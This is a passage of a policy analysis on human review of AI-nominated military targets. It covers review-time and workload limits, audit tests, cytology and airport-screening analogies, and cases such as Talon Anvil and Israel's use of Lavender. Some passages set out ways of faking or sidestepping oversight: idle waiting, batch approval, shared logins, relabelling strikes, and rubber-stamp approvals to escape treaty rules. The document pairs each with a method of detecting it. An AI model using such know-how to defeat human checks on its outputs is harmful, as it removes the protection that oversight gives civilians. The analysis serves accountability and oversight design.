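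This is a strong argument when two artillery batteries have spotted each other. If each needs four minutes to fire, a one-minute minimum review lets the enemy fire first. The argument is much less relevant to the number of targets a force can attack in a day. Under a ten-minute minimum, each strike comes ten minutes later however many reviewers there are, but a force with enough reviewers can still carry out the same number of strikes a day.

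Bo and Dorsey add that the theory behind the race for speed may not suit cities. The theory holds that the side that observes, orients, decides and acts faster will win. Critics they cite say it came from settings such as air combat, where a pilot who hesitates may be shot down. In a city, waiting may show that men on a roof are repairing a water tank.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, responds to the claim that human control must give way for the United States to keep its strategic advantage. He writes that such logic "could argue against any rule or restraint in national security". States accept bans on chemical weapons even though those bans also have drawbacks. A loss of speed is therefore not enough reason to reject a limit. Some limits may still not justify the delay, and a fixed one-minute minimum probably doesn't for the two batteries in open country.

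Even some supporters of faster targeting want fixed checks. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the retired US Army targeting officer Jesse Crifasi lists time as the most compelling measure of AI's performance in targeting, but he wants doctrine to specify the decision points that require human intervention. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024) goes further and argues that learning to reduce civilian harm would help the United States adapt faster than its adversaries in a high-intensity war. The evidence from Afghanistan supports this prediction only indirectly.

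### Time as part of what is feasible

The duty to take feasible precautions already allows for urgency, but what follows when the attacker caused the lack of time is disputed. Human Rights Watch argues that feasibility "is not infinitely elastic", and that a force that chooses an AI-enabled method leaving too little time to verify targets cannot use that shortage as an excuse.

Bo and Dorsey take a similar view of Gaza, quoting a source who said that the army sometimes shelled a wide area around a phone's location, killing civilians, to avoid the "little more work" of getting a more precise location. They find it hard to see how such conduct complies with the duty to take feasible precautions. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that software can generate target lists so long that staff skip verification entirely. She would judge a decision about civilian harm by what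 a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions with the information available at the time.

A commander could argue, with some merit, that feasibility depends on military considerations such as surprise and tempo, since the law does not require an army to fight slowly. But the duty to verify targets also binds those who plan an attack, often days before anyone fires. Even if surprise required 1,000 strikes in one day, it does not explain why nobody checked a building during the preceding month.

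The same reasoning might apply to staffing. A force that buys software to nominate 1,000 targets an hour, but employs only enough reviewers for 100, has caused its own shortage of time. Human Rights Watch's argument seems to cover this case, though a court might hesitate to tell an army how many analysts to employ. In the case of the launcher, the enemy sets the deadline, so a careful three-minute review may be the most the law can require.

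### Limits that bend

A force could keep fixed limits as the default and reduce them only for defined kinds of urgency. The table shows one possible arrangement for the cases above, again with invented times.

| Case | Minimum review time | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | None | None |
| Troops under fire | None, but a fresh look before the attack | The troops' own report of where the fire is coming from |
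| Launcher about to fire, in open country | 1 minute | Another sensor, if one is overhead |
| Launcher that a drone can safely follow | 10 minutes | Another sensor |
| Person at home, no imminent attack | 60 minutes | Evidence unrelated to the software's data |

Approving types of target in advance would save time without removing deliberation. Armies already do something similar. Lowrance and colleagues describe an attack guidance matrix, in which planners decide beforehand how to respond to certain targets. Before a battle, a commander could approve attacks on a particular model of launcher in a valley that staff had checked for civilians. The reviewer would then only have to confirm that the nominated vehicle was that model and that no civilians had arrived. The approval should lapse if the launcher drives into a town.

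Advance approval fits DiNapoli's view that people can control a system when they design and test, operate, or supervise it, and that less involvement at one stage requires more at another. But planning cannot correct a mistake in identifying the vehicle on camera. If the software labels an ambulance as a launcher, even a careful decision to strike launchers will lead to a strike on the ambulance.

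Waivers can cover urgent cases that nobody foresaw. Notifying Congress, as ARI proposes, would not be enough, because Congress is too removed from events to judge, for example, whether a lorry was about to leave. A useful record of each waiver would include how long the target had been in view, what the commander expected to happen during the required wait, and which checks the reviewer had skipped. The commander could choose a reason from a short list at the time and write the explanation later. "High operational tempo" should not be on the list, because it describes the attacker's workload rather than the target. An exemption for self-defence is also necessary, though commanders can interpret it too broadly.

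Software could also direct reviewers' time to the cases where its confidence is low. Lowrance and colleagues propose a controller that combines the software's confidence with the commander's tolerance for risk, each on a scale from 0 to 100. If both are low, a person must verify every stage. If both are high, the software carries out every stage except the last, when an officer decides whether to fire.

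Between these extremes, the controller combines several rules. With confidence at 66 and risk tolerance at 33, each lies halfway between two levels, so four rules apply equally. If one rule calls for maximum human involvement (scored as 1), one for the minimum (0) and two for a moderate amount (0.5), the average is 0.5. The target then gets moderate involvement, which means a person steps in wherever the software's confidence or the estimated risk fails a strict threshold.

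The experiments with students and the study of AI-assisted pathology reviews lend this idea some support, but software can also assign high confidence to wrong answers. Lowrance and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on summer images of exposed targets that makes mistakes with half-hidden ones in winter. Its confidence may not fall along with its accuracy.

The risk setting is more troubling because a single change to it could reduce review for every target in a battle, and much of the added risk would fall on civilians. A safer version would lengthen a review when confidence is low but never shorten it below the minimum, however high the confidence.

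The software should not decide alone what is urgent, either. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that systems which flag the most threatening targets can shape a commander's choices before the commander makes them. It calls for doctrine that requires these systems to show uncertainty, alternative targets and competing hypotheses, "even at the cost of speed". If a system labels a vehicle an urgent launcher, for example, it could also show that the vehicle might be a fuel lorry and has not moved for an hour. The reviewer could then reject the "urgent" label as well as the "launcher" label.

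Human Rights Watch would go further than any of these arrangements. It wants states to stop using AI as a basis for targeting decisions until they have adopted several safeguards, including limits on speed and scale that keep systems within their users' cognitive capacities. A moratorium would avoid arguments over exemptions, but armed forces would lose the minutes that software can save in finding a launcher.

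If a force allows exemptions, somebody outside the targeting team should review them soon after use, while the video and the people involved are still available. The reviewer could check whether a lorry that was supposedly about to leave was already moving, and whether the second source that staff had no time to consult would have changed the decision. The review can show which exemptions to narrow, though it comes too late to help anyone killed by mistake. If most of the "urgent" targets in a month turned out to be parked vehicles and occupied houses, the force would know that its commanders were using the exemptions to save time.

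## Whether anyone could check compliance

A force can program its targeting software to lock the approve button for ten minutes, but the reviewer may still not read the file. An inspector might find from the computer's records that a unit had obeyed all three limits, and would still need other tests to learn whether anybody had examined the targets.

### What software can enforce

The minimum review time is the easiest limit to build in. The software records when a reviewer opens a nomination and rejects any approval that comes too soon. To enforce a workload cap, the software counts the nominations sent to each reviewer and stops sending more once the reviewer reaches the limit. It counts by login, so the cap works only if each login belongs to one person.

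Where a rule requires corroboration, the software can refuse an approval until the reviewer has linked a second source. If every record carries a code for its origin, the software can also reject a source it already used to nominate the target. But it can't reliably determine whether the second source supports the claim in doubt, such as that a man belongs to an armed group.

All three controls fail if a commander can order the strike by radio while the nomination is still locked. A force could prevent this by telling crews to accept only targets that carry an approval code from the system.

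No control of this kind measures attention. An eye tracker can show that a reviewer looked at a photograph, but the reviewer could still have missed an ambulance in it.

### Four ways to comply without reviewing

A reviewer who is tired, bored or under pressure can meet the software's requirements in several ways without properly reviewing the target, though most of these leave traces.

| Evasion | Limit it defeats | Test that would expose it |
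|---|---|---|
| Leaving files open while doing something else | Minimum review time | Compare the review minutes recorded for each person with the length of the shift |
| Approving files in batches | Minimum review time | Measure the gaps between one approval and the next |
| Sharing logins | Workload cap | Compare each account's activity with the duty roster and door records |
| Copying reasons or source references | Independent corroboration | Search for repeated wording, and ask reviewers to explain a random sample of files |

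The first test catches a reviewer who regularly opens many files at once so that their minimum review times overlap, because the total recorded review time will soon exceed the length of the shift. It doesn't catch one who opens a single file at a time and waits for the approval button to unlock without examining the file. Short gaps between approvals also need interpretation, since a reviewer may properly approve ten launchers in one field within a minute of each other.

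Searching for repeated wording has become a weak test, because a reviewer can ask a chatbot to write a different reason for every file. Asking the reviewer to explain a file in person is a better test. A supervisor might ask what the second source showed and what would have led the reviewer to refuse. This takes time, so it suits a small sample.

Tracking refusal rates takes no extra work. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and a careful reviewer catches 84% of its errors, as in the earlier example based on visual search experiments. That reviewer should refuse about 8.4% of nominations. The chance of refusing none in 50 would be about 1%, so a reviewer with 50 approvals in a row deserves a closer look. The comparison is fair only if the system assigns files at random, because a reviewer who gets mostly clear targets, such as howitzers, will have fewer errors to refuse.

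The test is slow when the software is very accurate. If the software is right 99% of the time and reviewers catch 70% of its errors, a supervisor would need to see about 650 approvals in a row to be equally suspicious. Reviewers can also defeat the test by refusing one file in 12 at random, which would produce a normal refusal rate but protect hardly anyone.

### Planted false nominations

Testing reviewers with planted errors exposes random refusals, idle waiting and most other ways of faking a review, because reviewers have to find the errors. The tests may also help reviewers notice rare errors, but their purpose here is to show whether a review took place.

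Airports already test their screeners with planted images. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Under EU rules, many airports take screeners who score below a minimum off the job until they retrain and pass a test, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* At the European airport they studied, screeners found 88% of the planted images.

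A few planted files are enough to expose a reviewer who approves everything, because one who normally catches 88% of them would miss three in a row only about once in 580 attempts. Measuring skill takes many more files. Reliably distinguishing a reviewer who catches 88% from one who catches 80% would take more than 100, which might be several weeks' worth.

The tests must also look real, because a screener who learns to recognise fake images can score well and still miss a real gun. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's test images, and estimated that 34% of such images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for items projected onto loose objects in a tray and 8% for items projected onto bags, so careful design seems to help.

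Reviewers could recognize a planted nomination by an odd file number or a missing phone record. The best plants would be based on the force's own past mistakes, with the names and places changed, such as a school that an old database listed as part of a naval base. Someone outside the targeting team should choose the files and keep the scores, because a shift supervisor who has to meet a quota has a reason to warn the reviewers.

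### The 100-slide limit

Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have worked under a legal workload cap for decades. A screener, called a cytotechnologist, examines the cells on a slide for abnormalities. Most slides are normal, so a hurried screener can miss a cancer without anyone noticing for years.

The cap followed a scandal over cut-price "Pap mills" that gave screeners an incentive to rush. The Wall Street Journal reported on them in November 1987, and Congress passed a law on laboratory standards the next year. Some laboratories had paid screeners by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day, according to *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), an article in a pathologists' magazine.

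Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, now allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. The limit falls in proportion for shorter days, so someone who screens for four hours may examine 50. The cap therefore sets a minimum average time of 4.8 minutes per slide.

The regulation forbids laboratories to use the maximum as a performance target. It also requires a supervisor to set a personal limit for each screener and reassess it at least every six months. The supervisor bases the limit partly on a second examination of 10% of the cases the screener judged negative. Laboratories choose some of these cases at random and must finish the second examination before they report the results.

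Screeners with two jobs could once have read 100 slides in each. To prevent this, the rules apply the limit across all laboratories, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* makes screeners document the slides they read "for any other employer". This relies on screeners to report their own second jobs. An army could do better by using one login for all its programs, though contractors and officers on loan from allies might still not be counted.

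#### Counting half a slide

Machines that help with screening made the cap harder to apply. In 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an imaging system that picks out 22 fields on each slide for the screener to check, and allowed up to 200 slides a day with the device. Laboratories and inspectors counted these slides differently until the FDA clarified the method in 2010. A slide counts as half if the screener checks only the 22 fields, and as one and a half if the screener then examines the whole slide.

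A screener who is close to the limit has a reason not to examine a slide fully, because doing so triples the amount the slide counts toward the limit. A cap on targets could create the same incentive if a target counted for more when the reviewer sought a second source.

Some evidence suggests that the limit was too high for machine-assisted work. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) followed three screeners for eight weeks. The researchers first let them work at their usual speed, then encouraged them to go as fast as they felt was safe, and finally gave each a goal about 15% above that pace.

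| | Usual speed | Final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides that got a full examination | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides judged abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Missed abnormal cases, as the study measured them | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The rise in missed cases could be due to chance, and the study involved only three people. Its counts are also slightly inconsistent, since adding up the individual screeners' results gives 8.6% abnormal in the final phase instead of 8.3%. But the screeners' accounts support the main finding. They had raised their threshold for calling a cell abnormal and stopped discussing difficult cases with colleagues. Two used a timer to keep up. Sometimes they could not remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

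The 118 slides count as about 83 full slides under the FDA's later counting method, and the legal maximum for the 6.7 hours a day the screeners spent screening is about 84. They would have been within the cap even though they found fewer abnormal cells and, by their own account, thought less about patients.

The higher limit had a weak basis from the start. According to Elsheikh and colleagues, researchers in the trial behind the FDA's approval credited one screener with 230 slides a day by extrapolating from an average of only 4.5 hours of screening. The American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 slides a day by the half-slide count, and that screeners fully examine at least 15% of machine-assisted slides (CAP Today). In August 2026, New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed standards with a maximum of 80 gynaecological slides a day.

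Newer machines may justify a higher daily limit. The instructions for Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024) count each AI-assisted case as half a slide, which permits 200 cases a day. In the manufacturer's study, 12 screeners had median review times between 46 and 148 seconds, and the faster ones caught about as many abnormal cases as the slower ones. In Murphy's 2025 comparison, reviews took 70 seconds with this system and 138 with the older imager, and the two agreed about equally well with the final diagnosis.

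These results are good evidence that a better tool can save time safely, but they don't show what happens when an employer hurries people. Hologic compared naturally fast screeners with naturally slow ones, whereas Elsheikh and colleagues made the same people speed up. More than a third of the slides in Hologic's study were abnormal, so it barely tested whether screeners would miss rare cases. A company that sells targeting software could make a similar argument for counting each machine-nominated target as half. A force should ask for a trial in which errors are as rare as in real work and reviewers keep up the proposed pace for whole shifts.

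#### How well the cap works

Enforcement has been patchy. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspected laboratories, told Paxton that no laboratory had ever noticed its own breach before he found it with a calculator. Staff checked that nobody had passed 100 slides but forgot to adjust that limit for the hours worked. Bredt also estimated that laboratories set between 95% and 99% of screeners' personal limits at the legal maximum, so individual assessments rarely lowered them. There were rumours that some employers told people they could not go home until they had finished 200 slides.

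Ann Moriarty, who chaired the cytopathology committee of the College of American Pathologists, said that officials had chosen the original numbers "without any scientific backing". But Moriarty considered the workload limits one of the main reasons that quality had improved since 1988, and much more useful than the skill tests that screeners must take. This is one expert's opinion, and other reforms arrived at the same time. It is still a reasonable answer to the objection that an arbitrary cap is worthless, because the cap stopped the worst practices, such as screening 200 slides a day without a machine, even though it was too loose for careful work.

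### Twenty minutes at the X-ray screen

EU law limits airport screeners' continuous work rather than their total work. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), staff who screen cabin baggage "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images", and must then stop reviewing them for at least ten minutes. The same rule covers hold baggage, and it applies only when the images arrive in an uninterrupted flow.

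Such a rule is simple to enforce because the software can log a person out after 20 minutes and keep the account closed for ten. Inspectors don't have to decide what counts as a slide or how difficult it was. The evidence for the 20-minute limit is thin. In a laboratory simulation, screeners who worked for 60 minutes without a break detected threats as well as those who rested, though the breaks reduced distress.

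The limit would also restrict output less than it seems to. A targeting unit could rotate reviewers between the screen and other duties every 20 minutes, as airports do, and still have each one approve a target every 20 seconds while at the screen. The limit could supplement a cap on the number of targets, but not replace one.

### What totals can reveal

Without seeing the files, outsiders can sometimes show that reviews were impossibly short. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on Cigna, an American health insurer whose software flagged claims in which the treatment did not match a list of approved diagnoses. Company doctors signed the denials in batches, and a former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took ten seconds. According to internal documents, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

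The denial counts would have been enough to cause concern even without the 1.2-second figure. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had 41 weekdays, so a doctor who worked eight hours on each and did nothing else could have spent less than ten seconds on each claim, on average. California requires insurers to investigate claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively, and nobody can do that in ten seconds if it means reading a patient's records.

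Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Two members of its health plans later sued in federal court in California, citing the 1.2-second average (The Hospitalist).

The same calculation works for a targeting unit:

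longest possible average review = reviewers on duty × hours worked ÷ nominations decided

To check compliance with a minimum review time, an investigator needs the number of nominations reviewers decided, including rejections, not just the number of strikes. The United States struck 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours. If ten reviewers (an invented number) were on duty throughout and decided only those 2,000 nominations, they could have spent up to 29 minutes on each. If they also rejected 18,000 others, the maximum falls to less than three minutes.

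The formula can prove that a force broke a minimum review time but not that it complied, because the reviewers may have spent most of the shift on something else. It also gives only an average, so a unit could spend an hour on each of 20 buildings and two seconds on each of 500 people and still average more than two minutes. Separate totals for people, buildings and vehicles would make such short reviews harder to hide.

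Cigna's managers sent each doctor a monthly scorecard of cases handled, so they already had the evidence. A force that tracks its reviewers' output to make them faster would also have most of the data an investigator would need.

### Who could obtain the counts

An inspector general is probably best placed to check an American force's compliance. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand classified records, interview reviewers and compare logs with duty rosters, without publishing anything useful to an enemy. The office's independence is limited because the secretary of defense can stop an investigation on national security grounds, though Congress must then receive notice, and the president can dismiss the inspector general.

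Congress could require a regular classified report of nominations, refusals and reviewer hours, and withhold money if it did not arrive. Several of the Senate's 2026 bills would require audit logs or records of targeting decisions. However, Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) points out that the bills give little guidance on what a force must keep to reconstruct a decision. A log with only the reviewer's name and the word "approved" might comply. One amendment before the House Armed Services Committee would have incident reports cover "inappropriate reliance on AI outputs", but the reports could include only reliance that someone had noticed.

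Courts see such figures mostly by accident. The Pentagon's sworn statement about those 2,000 targets came from a lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Relatives of people killed in a strike would find it much harder to get reviewers' logs, because the government can ask an American judge to exclude evidence that would reveal state secrets. A military prosecutor could get the logs more easily, but normally looks at one strike and may never see the pattern across thousands.

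An ally that supplies intelligence or lends an air base has a different kind of leverage. It can ask how its partner reviews targets, and may want to know so that it doesn't assist unlawful attacks. It could make its help conditional on seeing monthly totals and the results of planted tests. This would work best between forces that need each other. A small ally that relies on American protection is unlikely to insist.

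Armed forces will object that an enemy could use these numbers to work out how many targets they can handle. That is a good reason to delay publication or show the details only to cleared inspectors, but a poor reason to keep no count, especially for a military that publicised how many targets it had hit in Iran.

#### The authentication pilot

The House defence bill includes an amendment by Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, that might help with shared logins. It would allow the Pentagon to run a pilot of up to one year on commercial technology for the "authentication and attribution of human authorization for consequential actions". The Pentagon would have to report the results to Congress by 1 March 2028.

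The text concerns access to computer systems and physical areas and does not mention targeting, and the pilot is optional. If the Pentagon applied the technology to target approvals, a fingerprint or face scan at the moment of approval could show that the named analyst was present, which would make each reviewer's counter much more trustworthy. The scan would not show what the analyst had examined. The Cigna doctors signed their denials under their own names, but this did not make their reviews longer.

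### False assurance and misplaced blame

Some critics think closer compliance checks would not address the main problem with human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what they require. Green concluded that the policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable without making them safe, and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm.

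By this argument, a ten-minute rule for reviewing targets could do more damage than no rule. A government that would hesitate to let Lavender choose whom to bomb might agree if told that an officer reviewed every name. It would be falsely reassured if the officer had only the phone records that misled the software.

Green proposed putting the burden on the institution instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and evidence before the agency went ahead. A force could gather much of this evidence before a war by testing its reviewers with planted files. If they caught only a quarter of false nominations of people at the planned pace, the force would have to slow down, find better sources or stop using the software to nominate people. Secrecy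 would rule out a fully public review, but a legislative committee could see the results.

There are two replies to Green. One is that a workload cap, unlike most oversight policies, restricts the institution as well as the reviewer, so it reduces the number of targets a force can approve even if the reviewers are mediocre. The other is that a force might respond to the criticism by dropping the reviewer and keeping the software. Both have some merit, but neither supports a rule whose effect nobody has measured. Green's objection is strongest against a minimum review time with no planted tests, because the force would have records of compliance but no evidence that the reviews caught any errors.

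In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system often absorbs the blame, even when the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A reviewer with 400 files to approve in a shift could easily end up in this position. If the reviewer approved a strike on a school, the log would record the approval but not the fact that the reviewer had no realistic chance of noticing the school.

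More detailed records could make this worse by giving prosecutors a name and a time for every mistake. They could also protect the reviewer if they showed how many files were waiting, who set the pace and which sources the system made available. The law could then hold the commander responsible for the workload and the reviewer only for what a careful person could have found in the time allowed.

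The cytology rules suggest a penalty that follows the same principle. When a screener exceeds the limit, inspectors make the laboratory re-examine every slide that person read that day, according to Bredt. A force could likewise suspend every unstruck target from an overloaded shift until fresh reviewers had examined it. The commander would then lose the time saved by overloading the shift.

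## Where the pressure goes when review slows down

Suppose a commander wants 100 strikes a day, but reviewers working under a minimum review time can approve only 60. The commander might accept 60, or look for a way to carry out the other 40 without the slower review. The objection to fixed limits is that slowing one stage of targeting moves effort or risk to another if commanders still want as many strikes. This objection fails if demand falls or the force hires enough reviewers to examine all 100 targets properly.

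A force could get round a slower review in five ways:

1. Staff relabel ordinary strikes as self-defence or some other exempt kind.
2. A commander approves targets in bulk beforehand, so nobody reviews them one by one.
3. Senior officers delegate approval to lower ranks, so more people can approve strikes.
4. Staff shorten another check, such as the legal review or the estimate of harm to civilians.
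5. The force replaces reviewed strikes with autonomous weapons, which have no reviewer.

The best evidence that military staff use any of these methods to avoid slow checks is about relabelling and comes from the war against Islamic State in Syria.

### Talon Anvil

Talon Anvil was a secret American strike cell, a team that finds targets and directs aircraft to attack them. The New York Times revealed it in December 2021. According to a summary in Stars and Stripes (2021), the cell worked around the clock from 2014 to 2019, at times with fewer than 20 people, and launched thousands of bombs and missiles. The only leader on a shift was often a non-commissioned officer from Delta Force, an army commando unit.

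Before a planned strike, drones could watch a target for days or weeks while military lawyers checked the legality and analysts tried to tell fighters from civilians. Troops in danger could skip most of this by claiming self-defence. Officials told the Times that Talon Anvil improperly made that claim on numerous missions, even when the targets were far from any fighting.

The figure for such strikes comes from a Times article published a month earlier, which The Irish Times reprinted as *US covered up devastating air strike in Syria in 2019*. By late 2018, Task Force 9, the special operations unit that ran the cell, was claiming self-defence for about 80% of the air strikes it called in, according to an Air Force officer who reviewed them. The task force's soldiers were usually well behind the front lines, but the rules also covered local allies and allowed strikes on anyone showing "hostile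 intent" as well as on people who were shooting.

The 80% therefore includes genuine emergencies, and nobody has published a breakdown. In 2016, the United States relaxed the ordinary rules by giving commanders on the ground more authority to approve strikes, but this doesn't seem to have removed the temptation, since the officer's estimate came two years later.

Larry Lewis, whose work on Afghanistan supports slower targeting, told the Times that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose significantly in each year the cell operated. It reached ten times the rate of similar operations in Afghanistan. Some of that difference may reflect heavy fighting in Syrian cities, but people inside the system were also worried. Pilots refused to bomb questionable targets, and Air Force analysts argued with the cell about whether figures on the screen were fighters or children. Two sources said that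 members of the cell turned drone cameras away at key moments, which would also keep an inspector who relied on the video from seeing what happened.

#### The strike at Baghuz

On 18 March 2019, the task force called in an attack near the town of Baghuz, where Islamic State was making its last stand. A jet dropped one bomb on a crowd beside a river and then two larger ones on people fleeing. The attack took 12 minutes, and the strike log recorded it as self-defence.

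The officer who ordered the strike had looked at video from a standard-definition drone and had seen no civilians, according to a task force officer. A better drone was filming the same ground for a command centre in Qatar, where analysts had noted women and children. The analysts did not know a strike was coming, and US Central Command said the task force did not know about the better drone. The fast procedure did not require anyone to look for a second source, although one was available.

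*US says Syria airstrike investigated by NYT 'legitimate'* reported that in November 2021 Central Command defended the attack as "legitimate self-defense strikes". Central Command said the bombs had killed 16 fighters and four civilians, and that it could not tell whether another 60 of the dead were civilians. The defence secretary then ordered a new review by General Michael Garrett. According to VOA, Garrett counted 52 dead fighters and four dead civilians.

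In U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022), Garrett found no violation of the rules of engagement or the law of war. The review concluded that allied Syrian forces had needed help against a counterattack, and that the American commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were present. It also found that the commander had relied on data that was "not fully accurate", but was not personally at fault. Garrett criticised late reporting but found no evidence of a cover-up.

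The review answers the most serious accusation about Baghuz, but it examined only that day's strikes, so it cannot show how often the cell misused self-defence. Several current and former senior special operations officers denied a widespread pattern of carelessness. General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the campaign in 2016 and 2017, blamed civilian deaths on "the misfortunes of war".

Wes Bryant, who used to direct air strikes for US special operations forces, gave a fuller defence in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). Bryant argued that self-defence has no fixed distance limit, because gun trucks driving towards friendly troops can be an imminent threat while still miles away. Ordinary approval can take hours, days or weeks, which is too slow for troops in a battle.

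Bryant is right that distance alone proves little. But an exemption can be lawful and still cover so many strikes that the ordinary checks hardly matter. If four strikes in five qualify, a minimum review time with the same exemption would apply to only one in five.

### Israel's approval rules after 7 October 2023

The clearest case of delegation is an order that Israel's military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on thousands of militants and sites that had not been priorities in earlier wars, and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Previously, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that they would harm no civilians, and the limit had rarely reached ten civilians. These details come from *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley,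 2024), a New York Times investigation.

Under the order, officers needed senior approval only if a target was too close to a sensitive site such as a school or health facility. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, more than in the following eight months. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said its methods complied with the law. It called the conflict "unprecedented" and cited Hamas's tunnels and practice of hiding among civilians.

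Delegating approval authority can quickly remove a bottleneck. If a workload cap limits each approving officer to 20 strike decisions a day, authorizing 50 officers allows 1,000. But the Israeli order that delegated this authority also widened the list of permitted targets and raised the number of civilians at risk. Nobody can therefore tell how much harm came from delegation alone. A senior officer said the order was issued because the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat, so slow review was not the stated reason.

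Some American evidence suggests that delegating authority to approve strikes need not be harmful. Bryant quotes an official review from 2018, which found that delegation "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties". Junior officers may decide as well as generals if they have the same evidence and enough time to examine it.

#### Approving a list

Some Israeli units also came close to bulk approval. Three officers told Kingsley that their units treated a person as a confirmed militant if Lavender listed him. In those units, one decision to trust the list replaced thousands of separate decisions. Other officers confirmed a person as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. The military denied that relying on the list was policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so.

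A minimum review time is useless if it applies to the whole list. Ten minutes spent approving 37,000 names comes to about 0.016 seconds per person.

#### Shortening the civilian estimate

Officers sometimes estimated the danger to civilians by tracing the phones of a building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said the number of targets often made such careful methods impractical. Officers routinely used phone-based estimates like the one for the 50 buildings in northern Gaza instead. The model divided Gaza into 620 sectors and treated every building as if it had emptied at the same rate as its sector.

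From November, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned the Israelis that the model was inaccurate. Its estimates could also be out of date by the time of the strike. In one attack on a money changer, the last check on where he was and who was with him was seven hours old. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

A rule that covers only identification could encourage staff to cut time from other checks. Suppose staff spend 30 minutes identifying a target and 60 estimating the danger to civilians. If a new rule doubles the time for identification, and staff replace the estimate with a one-minute look at a model, the whole process falls from 90 minutes to 61. The force could then report longer identification reviews even though staff were taking less care overall.

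Gaza isn't quite an example of this trade-off, because identification often became faster too. Demand for targets put pressure on both checks. Limiting the number of targets would have addressed that demand more directly than setting a minimum time for either check.

### Weapons with no reviewer

Limits on reviewers give forces a clear incentive to adopt autonomous weapons, though there is no good public evidence that any force has done so for this reason. If a reviewed strike must wait ten minutes, a weapon that selects its own targets without that wait becomes more attractive. The switch would be most practical for targets that sensors can recognise, such as tanks or radars.

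International rules could create the opposite incentive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), countries met at the United Nations in November to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their definition of such weapons would leave out Maven, so a force could avoid the treaty by adding an officer who approves each target in a second. Rules for human reviewers and limits on autonomous weapons therefore need to cover the same attacks.

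In the United States, Directive 3000.09 already makes it harder to switch to some autonomous weapons by requiring a senior review, though the Pentagon can waive that review.

### When a rule would do more harm than good

A review rule can still help when staff relabel some strikes to escape it. Whether it does depends on how many strikes they relabel and how much more often those strikes hit the wrong target. The example below uses invented inputs. Without the rule, 10% of strikes hit the wrong target. With the rule, that share falls to 4% for reviewed strikes but rises to 15% for relabelled ones, because staff also skip checks on those that they used to make.

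| Share of strikes relabelled | Wrong strikes after review | Wrong strikes after relabelling | Total wrong per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 20% | 32 | 30 | 62 |
| About 55% | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| 80% | 8 | 120 | 128 |

Without the rule there would be 100 wrong strikes, so it does harm once staff relabel more than about 55%. The general formula is

break-even share = (w − r) / (e − r)

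where w is the error rate without the rule, r the rate for reviewed strikes and e the rate for strikes that escape review. Here it gives (10 − 4) / (15 − 4), or 54.5%.

The result is sensitive to e, the error rate among relabelled strikes. If e is 30%, the rule does harm once staff relabel 23% of strikes. If e is only 10%, the rate for all strikes before the rule, the rule cannot increase the number of errors no matter how many strikes staff relabel. A force should therefore worry most about an exemption that removes old checks along with the new one.

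The calculation also assumes that the force carries out 1,000 strikes with or without the rule. If the rule reduced the total to 800, staff would have to relabel about 77% of those strikes before the number of wrong strikes returned to 100.

The formula should leave out genuine self-defence strikes, which would be exempt with or without the rule, so Task Force 9's 80% should not be used directly. If 40 of every 100 strikes were genuine self-defence, staff relabelled 40 of the other 60, or 67%, which is above the break-even share. If 60 were genuine, they relabelled 20 of the other 40, or 50%, which is below it.

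Measuring e would also be difficult because staff may choose to relabel the most doubtful targets, which would have had a high error rate anyway. To find the effect of skipping the checks, investigators would need to compare similar targets that did and did not go through them.

### When scarce review improves the list

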